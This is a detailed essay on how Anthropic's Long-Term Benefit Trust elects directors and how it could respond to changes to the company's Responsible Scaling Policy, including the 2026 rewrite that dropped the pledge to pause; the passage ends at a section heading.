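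The board had seven members when Anthropic announced that the Trust had chosen a majority of the board, but Anthropic had publicly credited the Trust with choosing only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. It must have been counting a fourth director, most likely Liddell. The other candidate is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president, because from November 2024 stockholders other than the Trust could elect only two of the five directors. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital presumably held those two seats, so Daniela Amodei would have held a seat that the trustees could have given to someone else. But if Anthropic had been counting her, the Trust would already have had three of the five directors when Hastings joined in 2025, and it would be odd to announce a majority a year later.

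| Date | Event | Seats the Trust could fill | Directors it had chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First election due | 1 of 5 | None |
| May 2024 | Kreps appointed | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| July 2024 | Second seat phased in | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | Third seat phased in | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Hastings appointed | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Liddell joined as the sixth director | At least 3 | Probably 3 |
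| April 2026 | Narasimhan appointed as the seventh director | 4 of 7 | Probably 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps left | 4 of 7 | Probably 3 |

Anthropic's April statement implies that the Trust received one of the two board seats added in 2026, which preserved its nominal majority. If the other stockholders had filled both, the Trust would have gone from three seats out of five to three out of seven. Kreps's departure on 22 May then left the board with three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, so the Trust's first majority lasted less than six weeks.

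### Was the Trust slow to use its power?

The first complaint came in June 2024, when the forum user who had posted about the charter asked why the first election had come eight months late and how the trustees had picked Kreps. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* records that the charter answered neither question. In a later comment, the user called it "pretty concerning" that the Trust had not replaced two of its own members, Jason Matheny, who left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, who left in April 2024. The Trust had not filled Muehlhauser's seat on the board either.

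These delays were probably connected. The Trust's right to elect directors grew from one seat to three while it had only three trustees, so three people with other jobs had to recruit both new trustees and new directors, though they could have appointed more trustees first.

The longer delay came after the post. The trustees took about ten months to choose a second director after gaining the right to one, and at least fifteen months to choose a third. Anthropic made important changes to the scaling policy in the meantime. When version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, the Trust had chosen at most half of the directors, although it had been entitled for over a year to choose a majority.

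Anthropic can reply that it kept its public promise, since it said the Trust would elect a majority within four years and the Trust did so in less than three. That answers a charge of bad faith against the company, but it doesn't explain why the trustees waited. Anthropic had also suggested that a young company works best with simple governance and needs more checks as its effects on the world grow. This does little to explain the wait either, because the schedule already allowed for a gradual phase-in, and by November 2024 the company had passed the milestone at which its charter called for the stronger check.

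A better defence is that the trustees had less reason to hurry than the table suggests. If Daniela Amodei held one of their seats, they may have been content to leave her there, knowing they could replace her if they lost confidence. Good outside directors are also hard to find, and a bad appointment could do more damage than a late one. But the trustees have not publicly explained their thinking, and a co-founder who runs the company is a poor substitute for an independent director as a check on management.

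The trustees chose directors who had run large organisations, and none of them had made a career in AI safety. That is reasonable for a fast-growing company, but it leaves the board, like the Trust, dependent on Anthropic's staff for technical judgements about the scaling policy.

### The board after the listing

The Trust's single Class T share elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report on an early copy of Anthropic's filing to list its shares, gave the same number in September, before the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It said the other three directors would be Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and someone Anthropic had yet to name.

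The holders of Class A and Class F stock elect those three directors. The public can buy Class A shares, but the Class F share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the vote, so in practice the co-founders can choose all three. Outside investors had their own seat under the earlier charter, but the reports on the filing describe no seat reserved for them after the listing.

| Director | Position | Who elects the director |
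|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | Class F and Class A stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president; chair of the board | Class F and Class A stockholders |
| Not named in September | Not known | Class F and Class A stockholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; lead independent director | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The Trust |
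| Chris Liddell | Former finance executive and White House official | Probably the Trust |
| Successor to Jay Kreps, if there is one | Not known | Probably the Trust |

Two of the names are therefore uncertain. Razavi was on the board in April and would be an obvious choice for the third stockholder seat, but the description of that director as unnamed suggests that Anthropic had not settled on her in September. The reports on the listing also do not name a successor to Kreps. They confirm how many seats the Trust can fill, but not that it has filled them.

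Hastings is the lead independent director, according to an October Reuters report carried by KSL. Companies often create this role when the chair is an executive, so that someone outside management can speak for the outside directors.

The safety and risk committee's membership is good for the Trust, since the trustees chose Narasimhan and probably Liddell. Narasimhan also has relevant experience, because drug companies have to decide whether the evidence that a product is safe is good enough to sell it, and Anthropic said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. But the full board votes on amendments, so the committee's main contribution to a policy change is likely to be advice. The committee also has only two members, so if they disagreed, it would have no majority view to pass on to the other directors.

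Once most of the co-founders have gone and the Class F share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms. KSL compares this to the US Senate, where about a third of the seats come up for election at a time. Staggered terms make it slower to replace a board. If they apply to the Trust's directors too, the trustees might have to wait longer to replace a director at the end of a term, but this would matter less if they could still remove one mid-term.

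### The seventh director

The Associated Press gave a different count shortly before the listing. Its report, carried by Boston 25 News, said the Trust directly elects three directors and the other stockholders elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

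The two counts are probably compatible. The filing, as the Associated Press quotes it, says that Class T directors will be a majority of the board. A majority of seven is at least four, and the Trust directly elects only three, so the seventh director must also be a Class T director. Reuters and The Tech Portal counted all the Class T directors as the Trust's, while the Associated Press separated out the one who needs the committee's consent. Anthropic's wording, that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" these directors, allows for such an exception.

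It is more likely that the shorter news summaries left out the consent rule than that Anthropic added it after the September draft. Later reports still describe a power to elect and remove a majority of the board, including Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which covers the revised prospectus, and NDTV Profit's account of the registration statement.

The consent rule significantly qualifies what Anthropic announced in 2023, when it said the Trust would elect a majority of the board and did not mention needing anyone's agreement. The earlier charter entitled the Trust to three of five seats (60%), whereas it now fully controls three of seven (about 43%).

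There is a reasonable case for the rule. The public cannot dismiss the trustees, and if the trustees could choose a majority of the board alone, a few people with no stake in the company could take control of it. Requiring the founders' side to accept the decisive director makes this harder. The rule also prevents the founders from filling the seat with someone the Trust has not nominated. In the best case, the two sides would agree on a director they both trust, whom neither can dismiss alone.

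But the founders start with an advantage, because the seventh director will always be someone they found acceptable. The nominating committee can reject candidates it thinks would be too willing to side with the trustees. Once the director is in office, the trustees cannot threaten removal without the committee's support. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the directors if the two groups disagree.

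It is less clear how the founders would control the committee. Daniela Amodei sits on it, but she and her brother are the only co-founders among the directors Reuters named. Either both would have to sit on a three-person committee, or they would have to rely on a member who usually agrees with them.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board nominees, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one person or group holds most of the voting power in director elections. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and it is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on the nominating committee. That committee limits the Trust's power to elect directors.

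Boards usually appoint their own committees by majority vote, so the Trust's directors might try to change the committee's members. But the three directors the Trust elects alone would need a fourth vote. That vote would most likely come from the seventh director, whom the committee had to approve. Anthropic's charter or bylaws might also fix the committee's membership, in which case even four votes might not be enough.

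### How many votes a policy change needs

The scaling policy doesn't require a special majority for the board to approve an amendment. By default, Delaware law lets a board act if directors holding more than half of its seats attend a meeting and a majority of those present vote in favour. A company can set stricter requirements in its charter or bylaws. Unless Anthropic has done so, a change to the scaling policy needs four votes when all seven directors attend.

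Suppose the chief executive proposes raising the threshold at which a dangerous capability requires stronger safeguards, and the trustees object. The three directors whom the stockholders elect support the change, and the three whom the Trust elects alone oppose it. The amendment then passes only if the seventh director votes for it. Even an abstention would defeat it, because three votes are not a majority of the seven directors present.

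Vacancies change the result, sometimes in the Trust's favour.

| Directors in office | Votes needed if all attend | Result if the stockholders' three directors support a change and the Trust's own directors oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4 | The seventh director decides |
| Six, with the seventh director's seat empty | 4 | The change fails, 3 to 3 |
| Six, with one of the Trust's own three seats empty | 4 | The seventh director decides: it passes 4 to 2 or fails 3 to 3 |
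| Five, with both of those seats empty | 3 | The change passes, 3 to 2 |

If the Trust and the nominating committee cannot agree on a seventh director, the Trust's three directors can block any amendment as long as they all attend and vote together. Rejecting every nominee would therefore do little to help the founders loosen the scaling policy. But the Trust's directors could not pass anything over the other three's objections, so a deadlock would leave the existing policy and management in place.

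If one of the Trust's own seats became vacant while the seventh seat was still empty, the stockholders' three directors could loosen the policy without any support from the directors the Trust chose. The trustees were slow to fill a seat in 2024 and 2025. If they again took ten months, the company could amend its policy several times in that period, as it did between February and July 2026.

Absences can have the same effect as vacancies. Four directors are enough for a valid meeting of a seven-seat board, and if only four or five attend, three votes can pass an amendment. The stockholders' three directors could therefore pass one at a meeting with a single other director. Anthropic could prevent this by requiring that at least one director elected solely by the Trust be present, or by requiring four votes for any change to the scaling policy, however many directors attend.

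These counts assume that directors vote as the people who chose them would wish, but directors may not do so. Directors chosen by the Trust owe their legal duties to the company, and the trustees cannot tell them how to vote. Hastings or Narasimhan might be convinced by the chief executive's argument for a change even if a director elected by the founders is not.

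## What could the Trust do about a policy change it opposed?

Suppose the scaling policy required two authorised employees to approve every access to a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer want to drop the rule because it slows research. They send the trustees a draft on Monday, and the board will vote on Friday. The trustees think the change would make theft much easier.

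The trustees cannot block a policy change themselves. They can argue against it, and they can replace some of the directors, either before the vote or afterwards in the hope that a new board will reverse the change.

### Advising the board

The trustees would first need to know how much protection the rule gives. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that lets the trustees request from the company any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The trustees might ask how often the rule had stopped an improper access, what the security team thinks of it, and whether the company would pay for an outside security expert. The board cannot cancel this right on its own, though it could cancel the reporting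 duties in the scaling policy. But Morley and colleagues mention no deadline for the company's answer, and the trustees have only four days.

The trustees should therefore ask for a later vote. The board could refuse, but Delaware courts expect directors to consider the important information reasonably available to them before they decide. If the trustees sent every director a written objection with specific questions about theft, a hurried vote would look worse in any later lawsuit. But directors may rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them, so a short memo from management might be enough to answer the trustees.

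The trustees would have more leverage if management argued that the rule was pointless because rivals' models were just as easy to steal. A Risk Report that relied heavily on that argument would need the Trust's approval, and the trustees could warn the board that they would not give it.

The trustees could also object in public. Nothing Anthropic has published forbids this, although trustees who receive confidential information probably have to protect it. A public objection might worry customers and regulators more than a private one would worry the directors. A trustee could resign in protest too, but that would leave fewer people to use the Trust's other powers.

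### Persuading the directors

If all seven directors are present, the change needs four votes to pass. The trustees could defeat it by convincing the three directors they elect alone and the seventh director to vote against it. They nominate the seventh director but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee.

The trustees cannot tell any director how to vote. Directors owe the company a duty to judge the change for themselves, and one who opposed it only to please the trustees would be neglecting that duty.

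Company law would leave the decision to the directors. Under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, directors meet their duty to balance the different interests if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgement would approve. A vote to keep the two-person rule would easily pass that test, and so would a vote to drop it so that research could go faster. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the public benefit form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

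The Trust probably could not sue the directors for pursuing the mission too weakly. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. The Trust owns one share with no economic rights.

This freedom also helps the trustees, because a director cannot claim that he is legally required to put profit first. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a cost to near-term stockholder value. A director who thought that stolen model weights could cause a catastrophe could vote to keep the rule without much legal risk.

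### Replacing a director before the vote

By Wednesday, the trustees might learn that one of the directors that only they elect plans to support the change. They could try to replace that director before Friday.

The formalities of removing a director could be quick, because the Trust holds the only Class T share and does not need to win over other stockholders. Delaware law normally lets stockholders remove a director without giving a reason and act in writing without a meeting, though a company's charter can restrict this. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier version of the charter gave the Trust five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with half or more of the voting power, so the drafters seem to have expected that the trustees could do something useful in that time.

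But the trustees would have to agree first. There are four now, so they could split evenly, and the Trust's internal voting rules are not public. They would also need a successor who was willing to join within days and had no serious conflict of interest. The Trust once took about ten months to choose a director, and loops reported on 7 October 2026 that Jay Kreps's old seat was still empty.

Slow appointments in normal times don't prove that the trustees would be slow in an emergency. In a forum discussion, *The Time article is materially wrong about a bunch of stuff*, a former management consultant argued that a board can keep a list of people to appoint at short notice and still leave a seat open while a better candidate resolves a conflict of interest. The trustees may have such a list, but they haven't mentioned one. The charter also refers to an unpublished Voting Agreement to which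 the Trust appears to be a party, and loops points out that it might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

Removing a director without appointing a successor might achieve nothing. If the three stockholder-elected directors and one of the Trust's directors supported the change, and the other three opposed it, removing the Trust's director who supported it would turn a 4–3 vote into a 3–3 tie. The proposal would then fail under Delaware's default rule. But according to loops, the charter in force in early October 2026 let the chief executive break ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could have used that power to pass the change. The trustees might claim that he had a conflict because faster research would raise the value of his shares, but other stockholders would gain in the same way, so the claim would probably fail.

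With Kreps's seat empty, the board in early October had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders. Because of the tie-break, management could have dropped the safeguard even if all the Trust's directors had voted against it. It is unclear whether Anthropic kept the tie-break in the charter it adopted for the November listing. If it did, the trustees cannot rely on a deadlock to protect the policy, and leaving any of their seats empty is a serious mistake.

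#### The trustees' own duties

Removing a director who would expose model weights to theft seems consistent with the trustees' duty to ensure that Anthropic balances profit with its mission. Removing one over a minor disagreement would be harder to justify, particularly as Anthropic expected the board, not the Trust, to make "the decisions of consequence". Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article on the final prospectus, describes the Trust's role as appointing and advising directors, not setting strategy in their place.

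*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* raises the concern that the right of the company and some stockholders to enforce the Trust Agreement is a loophole. It also reports, without having checked, an independent person's view that this right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the Trust breaks its rules. Even so, the right gives the trustees more reason to be cautious about acting than about doing nothing, because those who can sue them are more likely to object to the removal of a director than to a failure to remove one.

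### Reversing the change after the vote

A policy change could take effect the day it passes. The trustees could then replace directors and ask the new board to restore the old rule. Whether this works depends on who voted for the change.

| How the change passed | What the Trust can do alone | Likely result of a second vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4–3, with the support of one director the Trust elects alone | Replace that director | Rule restored, 4–3 |
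| 4–3, with the support of the seventh director | Nothing that changes the count | Rule stays dropped, 4–3 |
| 7–0 | Replace the three directors it elects alone | Rule stays dropped, 4–3 |
| 3–3 with the chief executive's extra vote, and one of the Trust's own three seats empty | Fill the seat | Rule restored, 4–3 |
| 3–3 with the chief executive's extra vote, and the seventh seat empty | Nominate someone whom the committee must accept | Depends on that person |

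The results hold if the new directors agree with the trustees, the stockholder-elected directors do not, and nobody else changes their mind. In that case, the Trust can restore the rule only if the seventh director also wants it back.

The trustees could ask candidates what they think about security, but they could not properly require a candidate to promise to vote for the old rule. A new director might study the evidence and conclude that management was right.

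A new board majority could order the chief executive to propose an amendment, though it could not formally propose one itself. It could probably also restore the rule by its own resolution, since Delaware law gives the board authority over the company's affairs.

With a successor ready and a cooperative seventh director, this might take a week or two. If the search took ten months, research would go on without the rule until then. Someone could copy the weights in the meantime, and restoring the rule would not undo that. The delay would matter less for other amendments. If the board had voted to publish Risk Reports once a year, a later board could return to the old schedule, and the main loss would be a missed report.

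Directors may become harder to remove once most of the co-founders have left and the board has staggered terms. Delaware's default rule for staggered boards lets stockholders remove directors only for cause, which usually means serious misconduct or neglect. Voting for a policy that the trustees disliked would almost certainly not count as cause. The charter can set a different rule, and may do so for the Trust's directors.

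### Could the board dismiss the chief executive?

The trustees might decide that the real problem was a chief executive who kept proposing weaker safeguards. They cannot dismiss him, as NDTV Profit notes, because the Trust has power only over the board's membership. The board could dismiss him, but the decision might again depend on the seventh director.

An earlier charter may have made this even harder. According to loops, it required certain decisions to have the support of either the preferred investors' director or 61% of the board. Three of five directors make up only 60%, so they would not have been enough without the investors' director. The decisions were listed in an unpublished investors' agreement, and it is unclear whether they included dismissing the chief executive. Anthropic had removed the clause from the charter by October 2026.

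If the board dismissed Amodei as chief executive, he would keep his board seat, because the Trust does not elect him. He would lose his extra vote in a tie, because the October charter gave that vote to the chief executive. His successor would have it only if they were also a director.

#### What happened at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried something similar. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors sat on a nonprofit board that did not answer to investors, and they had no duty to increase profits for stockholders. Altman still returned five days later. TIME described in 2024 how Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, venture capitalists, and the company's own staff, who held valuable equity, had put pressure on the board. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

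This is strong evidence that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive may have little effect if the company's investors and employees refuse to accept the decision. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, drew the same lesson, warning against assuming that power inside an AI company matches what is on paper. Anthropic's trustees would face a similar problem, with less control over the board than OpenAI's directors had.

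Anthropic's investors and clients asked Israel that weekend whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, partly because directors chosen by the Trust also owe duties to the stockholders. TIME concluded that those directors probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board had, which limited the Trust's influence. Dario Amodei told the magazine that Anthropic's checks and balances made such an event "much harder". Limits that reassure investors worried about suddenly losing a good chief executive could also make it harder for the Trust to stop a reckless one.

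TIME's conclusion is probably too strong legally. A director who owes duties to stockholders can still vote to dismiss a chief executive, and directors of a public benefit corporation may give weight to public safety when they do. A court would be unlikely to overturn the decision just because the share price fell, provided the directors were properly informed and had no conflict of interest. One commenter on *The Time article is materially wrong about a bunch of stuff* agreed that TIME's implication was wrong and thought the Trust had very strong legal power, but doubted that it had enough power in practice to govern a company through the arrival of transformative AI.

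The OpenAI case is a worse guide to a dispute about one safeguard. Few employees would threaten to leave, and few investors would revolt, over a board's decision to keep a two-person rule. The staff might even side with the trustees, since many joined Anthropic because they care about safety. OpenAI's board also gave a vague reason for its decision, whereas Anthropic's could explain exactly what the rule protected. A revolt would be more likely if the trustees went from voting down one amendment to replacing several directors, and most likely if the new board then dismissed Amodei. It could also extend to the Trust itself, because Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

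### Is the threat of removal as good as a veto?

A defender of the arrangement could argue that the trustees don't need a formal veto, because directors who know the Trust can remove them will take its objections seriously. Management would then avoid proposing changes that the trustees strongly opposed, and the trustees would never have to remove anyone. Approval of changes would also stay with the people responsible for running the company. Anthropic relied on this kind of incentive when it said that accountability to the Trust would lead directors to balance profit and public benefit appropriately.

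The argument is plausible for a long-running dispute. A director who repeatedly ignored evidence about catastrophic risks would have good reason to fear being replaced, and the trustees would have months to find someone else. If the trustees and the directors they elect talk often, a private warning might be enough.

The threat of removing directors is much weaker against a single amendment. Removing Narasimhan over one vote, for example, would deprive the board of his experience in judging whether medicines are safe. It would look like punishment for independent judgement and might put off good candidates. Anthropic is now listed, so it would have to disclose the removal within four business days, and investors would want to know the reason. The trustees would probably accept a bad amendment rather than remove a director over it, and directors can work that out.

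The threat of removal may not worry the directors much. Neither Hastings nor Narasimhan depends on a seat at Anthropic for his career. They would probably care about being publicly removed for neglecting safety, but that gives the trustees leverage only if the trustees are willing to explain the removal in public. The threat gives them no direct leverage over the three directors whom other stockholders elect, and little over the seventh.

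Small changes would be especially hard for the Trust to stop. Management could drop the two-person rule in one version of the policy, loosen the monitoring of access in the next and shorten the security reviews after that. Each change might be too small to justify removing a director, even if together they left the weights badly protected. A veto would let the trustees reject each change on its merits without dismissing anyone.

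OpenAI's current structure includes a veto of this kind. Fortune (2026) quotes Fried, a critic of such governance arrangements, as saying that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, still has veto rights over safety and security matters. Fried also argues that people should judge a governance structure by how it would work under less congenial successors, not just under today's leaders. By that test, a veto has a clear advantage over a threat that works best when the directors already respect the trustees.

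A veto over every amendment could delay useful corrections, and the trustees might use their consent to bargain over unrelated matters. Anthropic could avoid most of these problems by requiring the Trust's consent only for changes that weaken a safeguard, with the trustees deciding which changes those are. A weaker alternative would be a 60-day delay on any amendment the trustees oppose. For the two-person rule, the delay would give them time to get an outside opinion and find a new director while the rule still protected the weights. The board could still drop the rule after 60 days if the trustees had not persuaded enough directors or changed the board's majority.

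## What part did the Trust play when the policy was changed?

Anthropic has revised the scaling policy eight times, and under its own rules the board had to consult the Trust each time. In the policy's changelog and dated update notes, the company has described what it changed and usually why, but not what the trustees thought of any revision or when it consulted them. Readers have to judge the Trust's influence from indirect evidence, such as who was on the board and how the company answered its critics.

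The Trust was short of both trustees and directors for most of this period.

| Version | Took effect | Trustees serving | Directors the Trust had chosen | Directors it had the right to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 3 | 1 of 4 | 3 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 3 | 1 of 4 | 3 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 3 | Probably 3 of 6 | At least 3 |
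| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 3 | Probably 3 of 6 | At least 3 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 3 | Probably 4 of 7 | 4 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 3 | Probably 3 of 6 | 4 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 3 or 4 | Probably 3 of 6 | 4 |

The figures for 2026 include Chris Liddell as the Trust's choice, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Paul Christiano, the trustee with the clearest expertise in AI safety, left before the first of these revisions.

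### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

In version 2.0, Anthropic relaxed several fixed rules. It extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to spend time running tests that they could have spent improving them. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would trigger only more tests and faster preparation, instead of the stricter safeguards required under version 1.0. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development.

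On the same day, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It thought the risk was minimal in every case. But it loosened some of the rules it had broken, including the testing interval and a required safety margin that it did not know how to measure. A company may loosen a rule it has just broken because the rule was bad or because it was inconvenient. The trustees were well placed to give an independent opinion on that, but Anthropic didn't mention in its account whether they did.

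Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research into two levels, one for replacing an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically speeding up progress. At the same time, Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise, which led to the complaint described below.

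Anthropic adopted version 2.2 about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its third-level protections. The change narrowed the security standard at that level. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. The company argued that few employees could do this, and that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to trick the model than to steal it.

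Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people had believed the third-level standard was meant to stop even technical staff with authorised access to the models. He thought this would have been an unrealistic goal in the time available. This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet it, but the trustees had good reason to ask whether Opus 4 would have met the old one. Anthropic described version 2.2 as a minor revision and did not mention the Trust's view.

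### The complaint of May 2025

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, including the capabilities that would require the fourth level and the tests that would give early warning of them. Anthropic was now treating Opus 4 as a third-level model, but it had not published those tests.

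An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capabilities for the fourth level. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the warning tests were still missing.

The complaint about a lack of notice was partly right. In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic wrote openly that it had decided not to keep the commitment, because dangerous capabilities don't come grouped in discrete levels. In the shorter summary on its website, it mentioned only the replacement, a commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. NBC DFW reported the new thresholds but not the dropped promise. The spokesperson added to the confusion by citing the October 2024 revision, whose changelog entry doesn't mention the promise. If the company did drop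 it then, it waited more than five months to tell the public.

Obsolete asked what a commitment meant if Anthropic could withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company could update the policy at any time, and quoted the rule that the board approves changes in consultation with the Trust. The spokesperson described the procedure fairly but did not say whether the trustees had supported dropping the promise.

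The Trust was not in a good position to reassure anyone at the time because, as Obsolete pointed out, it was behind schedule in choosing directors. The article also referred to changes "significant enough to require LTBT approval", but no change requires the Trust's approval. That mistake is easy to make when Anthropic cites the Trust in response to a question about who can hold it to its promises.

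### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

The February 2026 rewrite of the policy was the most important test of the Trust's role so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public promise not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The rewrite, Version 3.0, dropped that promise.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protection is as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, as the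 old pledge would have. Anthropic also concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

Two weeks before Version 3.0, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. If the model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. Karnofsky started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, so Opus 4.6 was not the original reason for it, though the timing makes it look as if Anthropic dropped the threshold because a model was about to cross it.

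#### Who approved it

Version 3.0 needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the Trust first. Anthropic did not mention the vote or the Trust when it announced the new version. Its 2023 announcement did say that the board had formally approved the first version, according to a forum copy titled *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*.

Karnofsky led the drafting and took significant responsibility for the change. He described collecting private feedback on previews, and a mostly internal debate about whether the new safety goals would motivate people as strongly as the old pledge had. He rejected the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, and called this revision "a very long and effortful process". He never mentioned the Trust, which is odd in such a detailed account, though he was giving his own views and may have been keeping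 the trustees' advice confidential.

Press reports do not show what the directors thought either. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* attributed to a board member a remark about being tied to the mast. The remark closely resembles a phrase in the post by Karnofsky, who was not among the known directors, so it is probably not evidence of the board's view.

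It is also unclear which trustees the board consulted. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson served during most of the year in which Karnofsky was working on the rewrite, and left in January 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar replaced them about a month before version 3.0 took effect. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, served throughout. Liddell had joined the board only 11 days before the new version took effect. If Anthropic consulted the Trust only at the end, Cuéllar and Liddell would have had little time to study a policy that others had been working on for a year.

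#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped while other developers continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism.

Anthropic also said that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but such unclear evidence was unlikely to do so, particularly when governments cared more about competitiveness.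 Some of the safeguards it would have needed later might also have been impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the strongest level of protection for model weights was "currently not possible".

Karnofsky thought the old policy was distorting the company's judgement. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to build the required defences by then without pausing or nearly pausing, possibly for years. This created enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed the thresholds. He had felt that pressure, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

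This is Anthropic's best argument, because it should worry even people who trust the company. But Anthropic could have solved the problem without dropping the pledge by letting the trustees, advised by outside experts, decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The trustees hold no equity, so a pause would have cost them much less than it would have cost management. Under version 3.0, the company still makes that judgement itself.

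Karnofsky also considered keeping the old policy until the company needed its escape clause. He didn't think this would have been obviously wrong, but he expected other developers to learn from it that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also thought staff could not work towards the old goals and the new ones at once.

#### The reaction

Futurism suggested that Anthropic might be following OpenAI, which began with a commitment to transparency and later took billions from Microsoft. One commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility for getting governments to regulate.

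Williams and Freund changed their minds, but their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the pledge made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke the pledge would have faced public scrutiny, and perhaps regulators, whereas one that admitted to high risks in a Risk Report and justified the release anyway would attract less attention. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and thought Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if it believed that only collective action could solve the problem.

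On balance they preferred the new version, because they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it would not follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also valued the reporting on internal models, and noted that the company had not lowered any protection already in place. Their conclusion is reasonable if the pledge was as weak as they thought, but if there was a real chance that Anthropic would have paused, the public lost a valuable commitment.

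Williams and Freund suggested that the board should have to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They did not discuss what the trustees thought of the rewrite. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, expects the real test of Anthropic's structure to come when public benefit is costly. By Anthropic's account, the old pledge was about to become very costly, so the Trust's opinion would have been most useful on a decision like this one.

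### The four updates since

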